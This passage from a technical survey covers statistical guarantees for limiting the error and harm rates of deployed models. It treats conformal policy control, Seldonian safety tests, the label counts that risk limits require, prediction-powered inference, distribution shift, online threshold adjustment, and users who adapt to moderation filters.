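Prinster and colleagues first tested the method on *active learning*, in which a model chooses which records people should label next. The three datasets covered robot-arm movements, aerofoil noise and medical care use. Each run started with 48 labelled records, a fifth of them for calibration, and then added ten more, one at a time. The unrestricted policy tended to choose the records the model was most uncertain about. An artificial rule made a record likely to be infeasible if its features departed from the dataset's dominant pattern. The method had to keep infeasible records to at most 20% of those chosen.

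The method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the limit while the model's prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without the restriction. The design partly explains the lower error, because infeasible records came with noisier labels, so a learner that avoided them got better data. The calibration sets were also very small. With about ten equally weighted records, the imaginary worst case alone uses 9 of the 20 percentage points allowed, and at most one of the ten records may be infeasible. The policy therefore had little room to move away from the safe one at the start.

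The second policy experiment imitates protein design. The task is to find a sequence of 32 tokens, from a vocabulary of 32, that contains four hidden patterns of four tokens each. Any sequence with a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens is infeasible and scores minus infinity, much as a protein that cells can't express yields no measurement.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects sequences, produced about 100,000 scored sequences from a single feasible one. Prinster and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter language model on pairs in which the second sequence improved on the first, and used this model as the safe policy. They then improved the model over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two outputs. They chose this technique because earlier work had found that it produces many infeasible sequences.

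Without the cap, the infeasible share quickly rose above 80%. With the cap, the user could control that share through $\alpha$, and scores still improved from round to round. Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because infeasible sequences waste evaluations, according to Prinster and colleagues. If 80% of sequences are infeasible, only 20 of every 100 evaluations yield a usable score, whereas a 60% limit leaves 40. A much stricter limit would save more evaluations but keep the model's outputs close to familiar sequences. The gain is therefore evidence about search efficiency, not evidence that a 5% limit on harm would leave performance intact.

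Another experiment compared the method with a standard technique for optimisation under unknown constraints, on a two-dimensional artificial problem with a 40% limit on violations. The standard technique exceeded the limit at all three settings of its sampling temperature, which controls how strongly it favours the most promising points. Adding the cap brought violations well below the limit, with similar or better rewards. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the standard technique has no setting for a risk limit, but the experiment is meant to show the practical advantage of having one.

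### What the operator has to know about the policies

The guarantee assumes that the safe policy's true risk is within the limit, but an operator can only estimate that risk from data. With 500 labelled answers and $\delta = 0.05$, a safe policy with a true risk of 4% would fail the exact binomial test for a 5% limit nearly four times in five. Prinster and colleagues point out that the operator can easily check whether the safe policy passes on the calibration set, but this checks only its empirical risk. If no cap passes, the method falls back on the safe policy, which happens exactly when the data suggest that policy is too risky.

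The operator also needs the probability of each output under both policies. For a language model with accessible weights, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Many commercial services don't report these probabilities, and samplers that discard unlikely tokens give some outputs a probability of zero, which can break the theorem's third assumption. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities can also become very large for long answers. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely. The cap limits the resulting weights, but a cap low enough to keep them moderate may leave little of the new policy's behaviour. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio when exact probabilities are unavailable, but they note that estimation error invalidates the guarantees of earlier methods that did this.

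In later rounds, the exact weights are impractical to compute even when the probabilities are known. The calibration data then come from several policies, each chosen partly from earlier data, and an exact weight is a sum over all possible orders of the examples. With 20 examples, there are more than $10^{18}$ orders. The implementation instead treats all past examples as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. It also estimates $w_{\max}$ as the largest weight among sampled outputs, whereas the theorem uses the largest among all possible outputs, so the estimate can be too low.

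These approximations matter less in the first round. If all the labelled answers are independent draws from one safe policy, the simple weights $\pi_\beta/\pi_0$ are exact and the operator can use the bound $\beta/\psi(\beta)$ instead of a sampled maximum, which leaves only the error in estimating $\psi(\beta)$. The experiments for later rounds are encouraging, but they used a procedure that the theorem does not cover.

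Aldirawi and colleagues give a different bound for weighted losses that does not depend on stability, but its remainder grows linearly with the largest weight. Their unweighted remainder was 8 points for 500 examples and 100 thresholds, so the bound would be of little use with weights of up to 9.1. Truncating large weights makes the estimate less variable but generally biases it. Capping the policy itself avoids this bias because the deployed policy then has the smaller weights.

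### Testing a candidate before deployment

An older approach asks only whether one particular new policy is safe enough. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms of this kind *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour $g$, where positive values are unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

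$$\mathbb{P}(g(\hat\pi) \le 0) \ge 1-\delta,$$

which is a high-confidence guarantee for $\hat\pi$, the policy it returns.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate that seems likely to pass a safety test and the other part to run the test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) uses the same split to avoid multiple comparisons and gives the larger share of the data to the test.

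Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The initial policy calculated a dose before each meal, and the algorithm used importance sampling on the resulting records to evaluate alternatives. A new policy was unacceptable if it increased the prevalence of low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. A standard algorithm that used the same estimates and chose the policy with the best predicted result often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data.

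Its measure $g$ compares the new policy with the initial one, so it does not need Conformal Policy Control's premise that the initial policy's risk is known in advance to be below some absolute limit. However, if the initial policy is dangerous, a new policy that is no worse can still be dangerous. The diabetes algorithm was also only "quasi-Seldonian", the paper's term for methods that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating an average as normally distributed.

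The brief and detailed answers show why such an assumption is used. Testing the fine-tuned policy at $\delta = 0.05$ with 500 labelled answers and weights of up to 9.1 requires a margin of 50 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality. A normal approximation requires about six, but it is unreliable when a few heavily weighted errors dominate the estimate. Thinning the sample allows an exact test, but 55 answers are too few to certify a 5% limit, even if none is wrong.

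*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same division of data to fine-tuning language models, and tests a high-confidence upper bound on unsafe behaviour. Other work tries to give up less data to the split or to choose among more candidates. *SNPL* (2025) first narrows a set of policies using a method that depends little on any single example, then computes corrected bounds for all the remaining policies. If none passes, it returns the baseline. Its safety guarantee is also asymptotic. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) keeps the split and adopts a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement over the baseline supports the change.

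Prinster and colleagues see the main difference between the approaches as certifying a policy versus regulating it. A Seldonian algorithm can reject a fine-tuned model from another developer, whereas the cap can make that model usable by restricting how it samples. An operator can also combine the two by testing capped policies as candidates, and could do so by applying fixed-sequence testing to a list of caps, starting with the smallest.

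With the example's 500 answers, thinning at each cap and an exact test with $\delta = 0.05$ would let the assistant answer about 14% of questions in detail, compared with 38% under the average guarantee and 10% under the safe policy. A bound designed for weighted losses might do somewhat better than thinning, but it would still be limited because the safe policy's data contains few detailed answers. An operator who wants high confidence may do better to deploy a slightly more detailed policy first, label its answers, and use them to certify the next step.

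## How many labelled examples a limit requires

The 55 or so answers that thinning left in the last example were about four too few to certify a 5% limit with $\delta = 0.05$. If a policy's true risk is exactly $\alpha$, the chance that $n$ independent examples contain no errors is $(1-\alpha)^n$. The operator can rule out that risk only if this chance is at most $\delta$, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

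For small limits, this minimum is close to $\log(1/\delta)/\alpha$, or about $3/\alpha$ when $\delta = 0.05$. The average guarantee adds only one imaginary error, so it requires fewer examples, $n \ge 1/\alpha - 1$.

| Risk limit | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for high confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ | Minimum for high confidence, $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
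| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | About 3.0 million | About 4.6 million |

A better statistical method can't lower the high-confidence minimum. If a policy's risk is just above 5%, a sample of 58 has about a 5.1% chance of containing no errors, which makes it indistinguishable from a sample from a policy that never errs. Any method that always certifies the error-free policy from 58 examples would therefore certify the riskier one more than 5% of the time.

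A calibration set of the minimum size still gives little information. Take an assistant that would get 30% of questions wrong if it answered everything. With 19 labels and the average guarantee, its true risk is above 5% for 38% of calibration sets and above 10% for 14% of them. With 59 labels, the high-confidence rule keeps the risk within 5% for 95% of sets, but it has to exclude every wrong draft in the sample, including any with high scores. In the example with easy, medium and hard questions, this reduces average coverage to 61%, compared with 86% for 500 labels. About one operator in six who uses 59 labels gets an assistant that answers fewer than 30% of questions.

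### Enough labels to pass most of the time

The minimum assumes a sample without errors, which is unlikely unless the true risk is far below the limit. A fixed threshold with a true risk of 1% fails the test for a 5% limit in 45% of samples of 59, because a single error is enough to fail it. To plan a calibration set, the operator should guess the true risk $r$ and ask how many labels would give a good chance of passing. For a 90% chance at $\delta = 0.05$, a normal approximation gives

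$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)} + 1.282\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{\alpha - r}\right)^2.$$

For a limit of 5% and a true risk of 3%, this is about 830 labels, or 14 times the minimum. The table uses exact calculations for the smaller numbers.

| True risk at the threshold | Chance of passing a 5% limit with 500 labels | Labels needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 153 |
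| 2% | 97% | 311 |
| 3% | 67% | About 830 |
| 4% | 22% | About 3,700 |
| 4.5% | 9% | About 15,600 |

Halving the gap between a threshold's true risk and the limit takes roughly four times as many labels. An operator with few labels therefore has to accept a threshold whose true risk is well below the limit, and so withhold some answers that more labels would have allowed.

### Rare harms

For a limit of one in a million, even the minimum of three million labels is usually out of reach. At one minute each, they would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Such a low limit is still reasonable for a large service, because at that rate a system that handles a million requests a day produces one harmful output a day on average.

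A small trial without incidents is weak evidence about such rates. If 3,000 outputs contain no harm, the operator can rule out rates above about 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean a million harmful outputs in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour at deployment scale by extrapolating from smaller tests. They estimate each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and measure how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested. The method is useful for finding problems early, but it can't replace a high-confidence guarantee because it assumes that the trend continues beyond the data.

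### Only some labels count

Only released answers count towards $n$ for the selective error rate, so a stricter threshold leaves fewer examples from which to estimate its error rate. At a 5% limit and $\delta = 0.05$, a threshold that releases 100 answers passes with at most one error, and one that releases 300 passes with at most eight. A threshold that releases 50 can't pass even with no errors, though it may well have the lowest true error rate of the three. Passing requires at least 59 released answers, which at 10% coverage means labelling about 590 questions.

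Setting a separate limit for each group divides the data again. Suppose 2% of the assistant's questions are in a rare language, and the operator wants the error rate in that language to be at most 5%. A random sample of 500 contains about ten such questions. Reaching the minimum of 59 takes about 2,950 random labels. A 90% chance of passing when the true risk is 3% requires 830 questions in that language, or more than 40,000 random labels. If software can recognise the language before anyone labels the question, the operator can sample from that language directly and needs only the 59 or 830 labels. If the operator wants a 95% chance that the guarantees for 20 languages all hold, dividing $\delta$ equally among them raises the minimum to 117 labels per language.

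Some groups don't have enough members to sample. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lung cancer dataset with 181 patients, of whom only 31 had mesothelioma. Limiting the error rate on mesothelioma to 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 mesothelioma cases not used to train the classifier. The paper's alternative has no minimum sample size because it calculates the threshold from a model in which both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. The guarantee then depends on that model, and 31 cases are too few to check whether it describes the most extreme 5% of patients.

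### Why individual inputs can't have their own guarantee

The smallest possible group is a single input. A patient would like a guarantee that the error rate is at most 5% for someone exactly like them, and a user would like the same for the question they just typed. No useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions.

If almost every question is new, a given question $x$ has practically no chance of appearing in the calibration set. The calibration data therefore look the same whether the assistant's draft for $x$ is right or wrong. If the draft is wrong, the assistant may release it for at most 5% of calibration sets, so it can't release the draft more often when it is right. The same holds for every new question, so the assistant could answer only about 5% of them, however good its drafts were.

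*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the corresponding result for numerical predictions, which goes back to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. A method that guarantees coverage at almost every input, for every possible population, must give ranges of infinite average length wherever no single input has positive probability. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) points to similar impossibility results for estimating the mean outcome at a given input. The assistant's error probability on a particular question is such a mean.

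A weaker guarantee would cover every group that makes up at least, say, 10% of the population. A crude way to provide it is to hold the overall error rate to at most 0.5%. No such group can then have an error rate above 5%, because even if all the errors fell in that group, they would affect at most a twentieth of it. This raises the minimum calibration set from 19 to 199 examples for the average guarantee and from 59 to 598 for high confidence. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, measured by the average length of its ranges. The guarantee needs so many examples because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of in advance, such as whichever 10% of questions the assistant handles worst.

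The workable compromise is to name the groups beforehand. Barber and colleagues consider groups of similar patients and show that how hard the guarantee is to achieve depends on how complex the collection of groups is. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) lets the threshold depend on chosen features of a prompt. The system returns a set of sampled answers that should include at least one correct answer, and the average guarantee holds for every group the features can express. In a simulation with 10,000 calibration prompts and a 10% error target, a single threshold failed too often on hard prompts and was stricter than necessary on easy ones. With the feature-dependent threshold, the error rate stayed close to 10% across ten levels of difficulty.

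There is also a high-confidence version, which assumes bounded features, a penalty on large coefficients and a score distribution without sudden jumps. However, its inequality averages over all prompts, so it doesn't give high confidence for each group separately.

Another option is to assume that similar inputs have similar error rates, so that labels for one input help estimate the error rate for others like it. Methods that rely on this assumption typically reach the target for each input only as the number of labelled examples approaches infinity.

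### Getting more from the same labels

Improving the score is often the most effective way to reduce the number of labels needed. If a better score moves more of the wrong drafts below the threshold, the true risk at the same coverage falls. A fall from 4% to 2% reduces the labels needed for a 5% limit from about 3,700 to 311. The improvement has to come from separate data, though, and can require many more examples than calibration. Messoudi and Mansar used about 10,000 training examples for the fine-tuning that let them certify many more thresholds, while their calibration sets had between 250 and 1,051.

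Testing fewer thresholds also reduces the number of labelled examples required when the method divides $\delta$ among the thresholds. At a 5% limit, the minimum is 59 examples for one threshold, 117 for 20 and 194 for 1,000. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows how much this can matter with little data. It tested eleven open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with 200 calibration questions per set, using the confidence each model stated with its answer. Every distinct confidence value was a candidate threshold, about 20 per model on average. The procedure certified three of the 22 combinations of model and task at a limit of 20%, and none at 10%.

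The strongest model got only 8.2% of the test questions wrong on one task, so it could probably have answered every question within the 10% limit. But with $\delta$ divided among 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 calibration questions can get at most eight wrong (4%) and still pass. A single threshold fixed in advance would allow 12 errors, but a model with a true risk of 8.2% would still need about 2,200 labels for a 90% chance of passing. Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing $\delta$, but the candidates must be put in a sensible order in advance.

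The choice of bound matters most for strict limits. A threshold with no observed errors needs 600 labels to pass a 5% limit under the simple Hoeffding bound, compared with 59 under the exact binomial bound. For a 0.1% limit, it needs about 1.5 million labels under the Hoeffding bound and 2,995 under the exact bound. The exact bound assumes independent examples and losses of 0 or 1.

#### Choosing which cases to label

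A random sample includes many cases whose labels add little information about the risk. Suppose the operator wants to test a policy that answers only easy and medium questions and has a true risk of 3.6%. Hard questions have a loss of 0 under this policy whatever their labels, so the operator doesn't need to label them. If the operator gives 40% of the labels to easy questions and 60% to medium ones, then weights each error rate by how common that type of question is, the estimate is as precise as one from a random sample about 1.5 times as large.

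For this *stratified* labelling, the operator must know each type's share of the population. The operator also has to guess the error rates roughly to choose the split, but a bad guess only wastes labels and doesn't bias the estimate. The exact binomial bound no longer applies to the weighted total, so the operator needs a bound for weighted losses.

When harm is rare, an operator can sample more heavily where harm is likely and give those cases less weight in the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of weighted sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful outputs from 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The weights are correct only if every harmful case has a known, positive chance of selection. If an operator labels only the messages that a keyword filter flags, the estimate misses any harm without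 those keywords. Very uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size.

#### Machine labels with a human correction

A language model can grade far more drafts than people can, but its grades may be biased. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of human labels to correct them. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss according to a person and $\tilde\ell_i$ the loss according to the machine, and suppose people label $n$ drafts while the machine grades those and $N$ others. The combined estimate is

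$$\hat R_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}\tilde\ell_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i).$$

The second term measures the machine's average error and removes it, so the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the machine's grades are. If $N$ is very large, nearly all the sampling error comes from differences between the human and machine grades.

Those disagreements have to be rare compared with the errors. Suppose 4% of the assistant's answers are wrong and people have labelled 500. If the machine grader disagrees with people on 1% of answers, equally often in each direction, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 1,900 human labels. If it disagrees on 5%, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 380, which is worse than using the 500 human labels alone. When 5% of answers are wrong, a grader that marks every answer as right agrees with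 people 95% of the time, so 95% agreement doesn't show that a grader is reliable.

The operator can limit the damage by giving the machine grades less weight. With the best weight and plentiful machine grades, the share of human labels saved equals the squared correlation between the human labels and the machine grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this relationship to rank automatic measures of translation quality. In the example, the better grader saves 76% of the human labels and the worse one saves 12%.

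Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a yes-or-no judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can save more than half of the human labels. In their experiments, they found larger savings only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. An operator whose model is the best available therefore shouldn't expect to save more than half.

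The combined method can also require more labels than using human labels alone, because the operator has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data and $n$ labels, the combined estimate beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.04 for 500. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports two cases where it needed more labels. With a weak model of deforestation, it needed 40 labels to reach a conclusion that human labels alone reached with 35. In a study of proteins with only 1,000 unlabelled examples, it needed 869 labels instead of 652.

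*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) applies the idea to thresholds by calculating an upper confidence bound from the combined estimate at each one. The high-confidence guarantee holds even if the machine labels are wrong, provided the labelled and unlabelled cases are independent draws from the same population and the grader is fixed beforehand. In a test on images, the chosen policy tended to be less conservative and less variable with this method, especially when the machine labels were reasonably accurate. Many simpler versions rely on a normal approximation, which Gao and colleagues warn can fail in small samples.

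Machine labels don't lower the minimum number of human labels. A machine grader that finds no harm in a million outputs might still miss a kind of harm that occurs in 0.1% of them, and only human labels can rule that out. Without an assumption about what the grader misses, this again takes 2,995 human-labelled outputs, none of them harmful.

### When no threshold passes

If no threshold passes, the system should take its conservative action on every input, such as abstaining, blocking the message or handing the case to a person. Shen calls a refusal to certify "an informative output, not a failure mode", because a procedure that always returns a threshold would sometimes deploy a model that shouldn't act alone. The conservative action also has drawbacks, such as blocking harmless messages or taking up hours of reviewers' time. If it can cause harm, the operator needs separate evidence that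 it is safe.

When a threshold fails, whether more labels would help depends on how many errors were observed. With 20 errors among 500 questions, a threshold fails a 5% limit, but its true risk may be about 4%, and a few thousand more labels could show whether it is below 5%. With 30 errors, more labels would probably only confirm that the risk is too high, so the operator should use them on a stricter threshold, a better score or a better model.

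Testing again after each failure gives a bad threshold more chances to pass, so an operator who plans two tests should run each at $\delta = 0.025$. The betting bound allows repeated checks as labels arrive, because its guarantee covers every stage of the betting. It is also a mistake to raise the limit until a threshold passes and then present that limit as the original requirement. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the operator can report the upper confidence bound. With 20 errors among 500 questions, that bound is about 5.8%, and whoever set the 5% limit can decide whether it is acceptable.

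## When calibration data do not represent use

More labels reduce sampling error, but every guarantee so far assumes that the labelled examples represent the cases the system will be used on. If they don't, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the risk on cases like the labelled ones, which may differ from the risk in use.

Suppose the operator of the question-answering assistant labels 10,000 questions to test a policy that answers only easy and medium ones. As before, 60% of questions are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard, with error probabilities of 1%, 10% and 40%, so the policy's true risk is 3.6%. With 360 errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2% to 4.0%, below the 5% limit. The operator then opens the assistant to new customers, and the mix changes to 30% easy, 60% medium and 10% hard. The true risk rises to $0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.10 =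 6.3\%$. A million labels from the old customers would only narrow the interval around the old risk, to between 3.56% and 3.64%.

### Reweighting old labels

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of questions changes but each type keeps the same error rate, so the operator can reuse the old labels by applying importance weights. Here the share of easy questions has halved, so each gets a weight of 0.5, and the share of medium questions has doubled, so each gets a weight of 2. The sample contains 60 wrong easy answers and 300 wrong medium ones, so the weighted risk is $(60 \times 0.5 + 300 \times 2)/10{,}000 = 6.3\%$. The operator needs new questions to estimate the new mix but does not need to label the answers to them.

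The correction fails if the error rates have changed too. If the new customers' medium questions have an error rate of 15%, the weighted estimate is still 6.3%, but the true risk is 9.3%, and unlabelled questions aren't enough to detect the difference.

Real questions don't come in three recognisable types, so the weights are hard to estimate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study a system that must keep its selective error rate within a limit and answer a minimum share of the new questions. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper bound on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify that the system meets both requirements, however large the sample. When nearly every question is unique, a sample of new questions doesn't show which of the old ones have become more common.

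Certification becomes possible if the operator divides questions into groups in advance and the shift changes only each group's share of the questions. This version certified a policy in only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, compared with 583 when the exact weights were known. There were no violations with either version. On a real shift, from questions about encyclopedia articles to questions about news, the procedure certified nothing.

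### How much a gradual change can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach. They give each calibration example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with smaller weights for examples the operator trusts less. They then bound the coverage lost when the data are not exchangeable:

$$\text{lost coverage} \le \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

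Here $Z$ is the whole sequence of examples, including the next case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with example $i$ and the next case swapped. The *total variation distance* $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the swaps do not change the distribution of the sequence, the bound is zero. With all weights equal to 1, the bound applies to ordinary conformal prediction. For a loss of 0 or 1, the lost coverage is the amount by which the average risk exceeds the limit. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same bound.

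The result can be too loose to use. In the example, the two populations of questions are 0.30 apart, and for independent examples the bound allows an excess of 51 percentage points. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the scores used in calibration. Here, those are the confidence scores of the assistant's wrong drafts, with all right drafts counted as identical. If the score depends only on the question's type, the distance falls to 0.03 and the bound to about 6 points, compared with a true rise in risk of 2.7 points.

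For gradual drift, the natural weights shrink with age, such as $w = \rho^k$ for an example that is $k$ steps old. If the distance from the next case grows by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the excess is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$, or $200\varepsilon$ for $\rho = 0.99$. After a sudden change, the bound is $\rho^k$, where $k is now the number of examples since the change. With $\rho = 0.99$, it falls below one percentage point after 459 new examples. Discounting also reduces the information in the sample. At $\rho = 0.99$, the weights sum to at most 99, so the imaginary worst-case example uses at least one percentage point of the 5% limit.

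Ordinary conformal prediction with a coverage target of 90% covered 85.2% of cases in data from the Australian electricity market, and the weighted version covered 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the same data, which removes the drift, the ordinary version covered 89.9%.

If the data turn out to be exchangeable, weights fixed in advance preserve the guarantee, whereas importance weights can weaken it. But the operator rarely knows the distances in the bound, and according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), estimating them is impractical without the two distributions' densities. The bound is therefore a guarantee only for operators willing to assume a maximum rate of drift, though it gives others a good reason to rely on recent labels.

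### Certified thresholds on changed data

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested how thresholds behave when nobody corrects for a change in the data. They used Learn Then Test with $\delta = 0.10$ to set thresholds for two small Qwen models that choose among listed options. The calibration data included news topics, film reviews and science questions. They then tested the thresholds on nine changed datasets, such as requests from bank customers, financial news, and familiar questions with reworded options. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests. The error limit was 10% of the answers given.

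| Rule | Limit exceeded, 0.6-billion model | Inputs answered | Limit exceeded, 4-billion model | Inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |
| Learn Then Test, highest option probability as score | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learn Then Test, learned risk score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned risk score, stricter of two certified thresholds | 3 of 27 | 35% | 2 of 27 | 52% |

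The first rule answers only when a set built to contain the right option has a single member, so it was not designed to control the selective error rate. The second and third use the same certification procedure with different scores. The learned score also uses the number of options, which may explain why its thresholds transferred better. For the last rule, Saeed and colleagues certified one threshold on the original data and another on two extra datasets, then used the stricter one everywhere. They found this rule while analysing the results and say it needs confirmation.

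In some cases, no threshold could have kept errors low. On the bank requests and financial news, the smaller model was wrong on 30–60% of even the 5% of decisions it was most confident about. When the experimenters deleted the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, the smaller model abstained only 36% of the time using the third rule's learned score, and the larger one only 17%.

Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, using datasets on which the models' overall error rate exceeded the limit. The thresholds failed to keep the error rate within the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a milder result for a method that replaces uncertain claims in a long answer with vaguer ones. Thresholds set on questions from 38 subject areas gave less favourable results on biographies, but the error rate stayed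 broadly in line with the targets.

### Monitoring and recalibration

Monitoring the inputs or scores for changes requires no labels. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of decisions that changed halfway through. Alarms based on the model's risk score or on the inputs' distance from familiar ones detected 97–100% of complete changes of subject, within 13 decisions on average. The same alarms detected at most 1% of changes in how often each answer was the correct one. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's predicted answers detected 95% of these changes for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 decisions, but it gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target.

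An alarm that doesn't use labels would miss a rise in the error rate on medium questions if the questions and scores looked the same as before. It also can't be used to determine which threshold is now safe. In the simulations, switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm reduced the share of streams over the limit on exam questions from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On a set where half the requests matched none of the listed topics, the switch raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%.

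Enough new labels from the changed population can restore the guarantee. Saeed and colleagues retrained the models on each new dataset and certified new thresholds on 160 labelled cases. With these thresholds, the smaller model answered 1.2% of financial news inputs and got 40% of those wrong, while the larger model answered 7.3% and got 27% wrong. The error rates are very imprecise because they come from about five and 22 answers, but they show that such a certificate may be of little use in practice.

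Each recalibration also adds a chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit. An operator who recalibrates every month with fresh labels and $\delta = 0.05$ has up to a 46% chance of breaking the limit at least once in a year. Dividing $\delta$ by 12 keeps this chance below 5%, but each calibration on 500 questions may then permit 12 errors instead of 16.

#### Adjusting the threshold after every answer

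Barber and colleagues describe an approach by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the target level for prediction ranges after every observation. A version for the assistant changes the threshold $t$ by a small step $\gamma$ times the difference between the loss and the limit:

$$t_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ t + \gamma(\ell - \alpha)\right).$$

A wrong answer raises the threshold by $0.95\gamma$, and a right answer or an abstention lowers it by $0.05\gamma$. The assistant abstains whenever the threshold is 1 or higher, so the threshold can never rise much above 1. Over any stretch of questions, each wrong answer beyond 5% of the questions adds $\gamma$ to the threshold's net change, which limits these excess errors to about $1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the limit is about 101 excess errors, or about one percentage point over 10,000 questions.

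This guarantee holds for any sequence of questions, however they change. It requires that every released answer promptly receive a correct label, and it controls the error rate over all questions asked rather than over only those answered.

Kotte reports that a rule of this kind reduced violations from 60% to 4% under gradual change but, at every step size tested, failed on the same 14 of 16 transfers as a fixed threshold. Part of the reason may be that the limit in those tests applied to the answers given. The printed formula also lowers the threshold after an error, which would release more answers. Unless the experiments used the opposite sign, they are weak evidence about the method. A separate monitor, which needs a label for every case and allows checks at any time, correctly certified none of the 16 transfers.

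### Users who adapt to the filter

People can respond to a threshold in ways that past data don't show. Suppose a moderation filter lets through 2% of the harmful messages in a log. A sender whose message is blocked can reword it and try again. If each wording has an independent 2% chance of getting through, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. Senders also learn which wordings work, so later attempts will probably do better than the first.

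When the operator of a spam filter changes its threshold, spammers change their messages in response. Suppose the filter blocks messages with a risk score of 0.5 or more, and spammers have learned to write messages that score 0.45. A threshold of 0.4 would block all of these messages in the log, but once the operator adopts it, the spammers rewrite their messages to score 0.35. The earlier guarantees assume that the population of messages stays the same whichever threshold is chosen, but here it depends on the threshold. If the operator recalibrates on last month's messages, the spammers adapt again to the new threshold.

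Messoudi and Mansar acknowledge that their benchmarks don't establish performance under adversarial shift. An operator could test this better by hiring testers to attack the filter at the planned threshold, with the same feedback and number of attempts as real senders. If each tester's whole series of attempts counts as one example, the usual bounds apply to senders who behave like the testers. The bounds don't cover more skilled or persistent senders, so for them the test can only warn of possible failures.

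The guarantee for adjusting the threshold after every case still holds when senders adapt to the filter, because it applies to any sequence of cases. But someone would have to label every message the filter allows before the next one arrives. Hiding the score and limiting repeated attempts are more practical and reduce what senders can learn, but neither provides a guarantee.

### Examples that come in clusters

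Like questions from the same user, turns of one conversation tend to resemble each other. Suppose the 500 labelled examples are ten turns from each of 50 conversations. With $m$ examples per conversation and a correlation of $c$ between their losses, $n$ examples contain about as much information about the average loss as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the 500 turns are worth about 135. If the turns in each conversation are always all right or all wrong, they are worth 50, which is too few to certify a 5% limit at $\delta = 0.05$ even without any errors.

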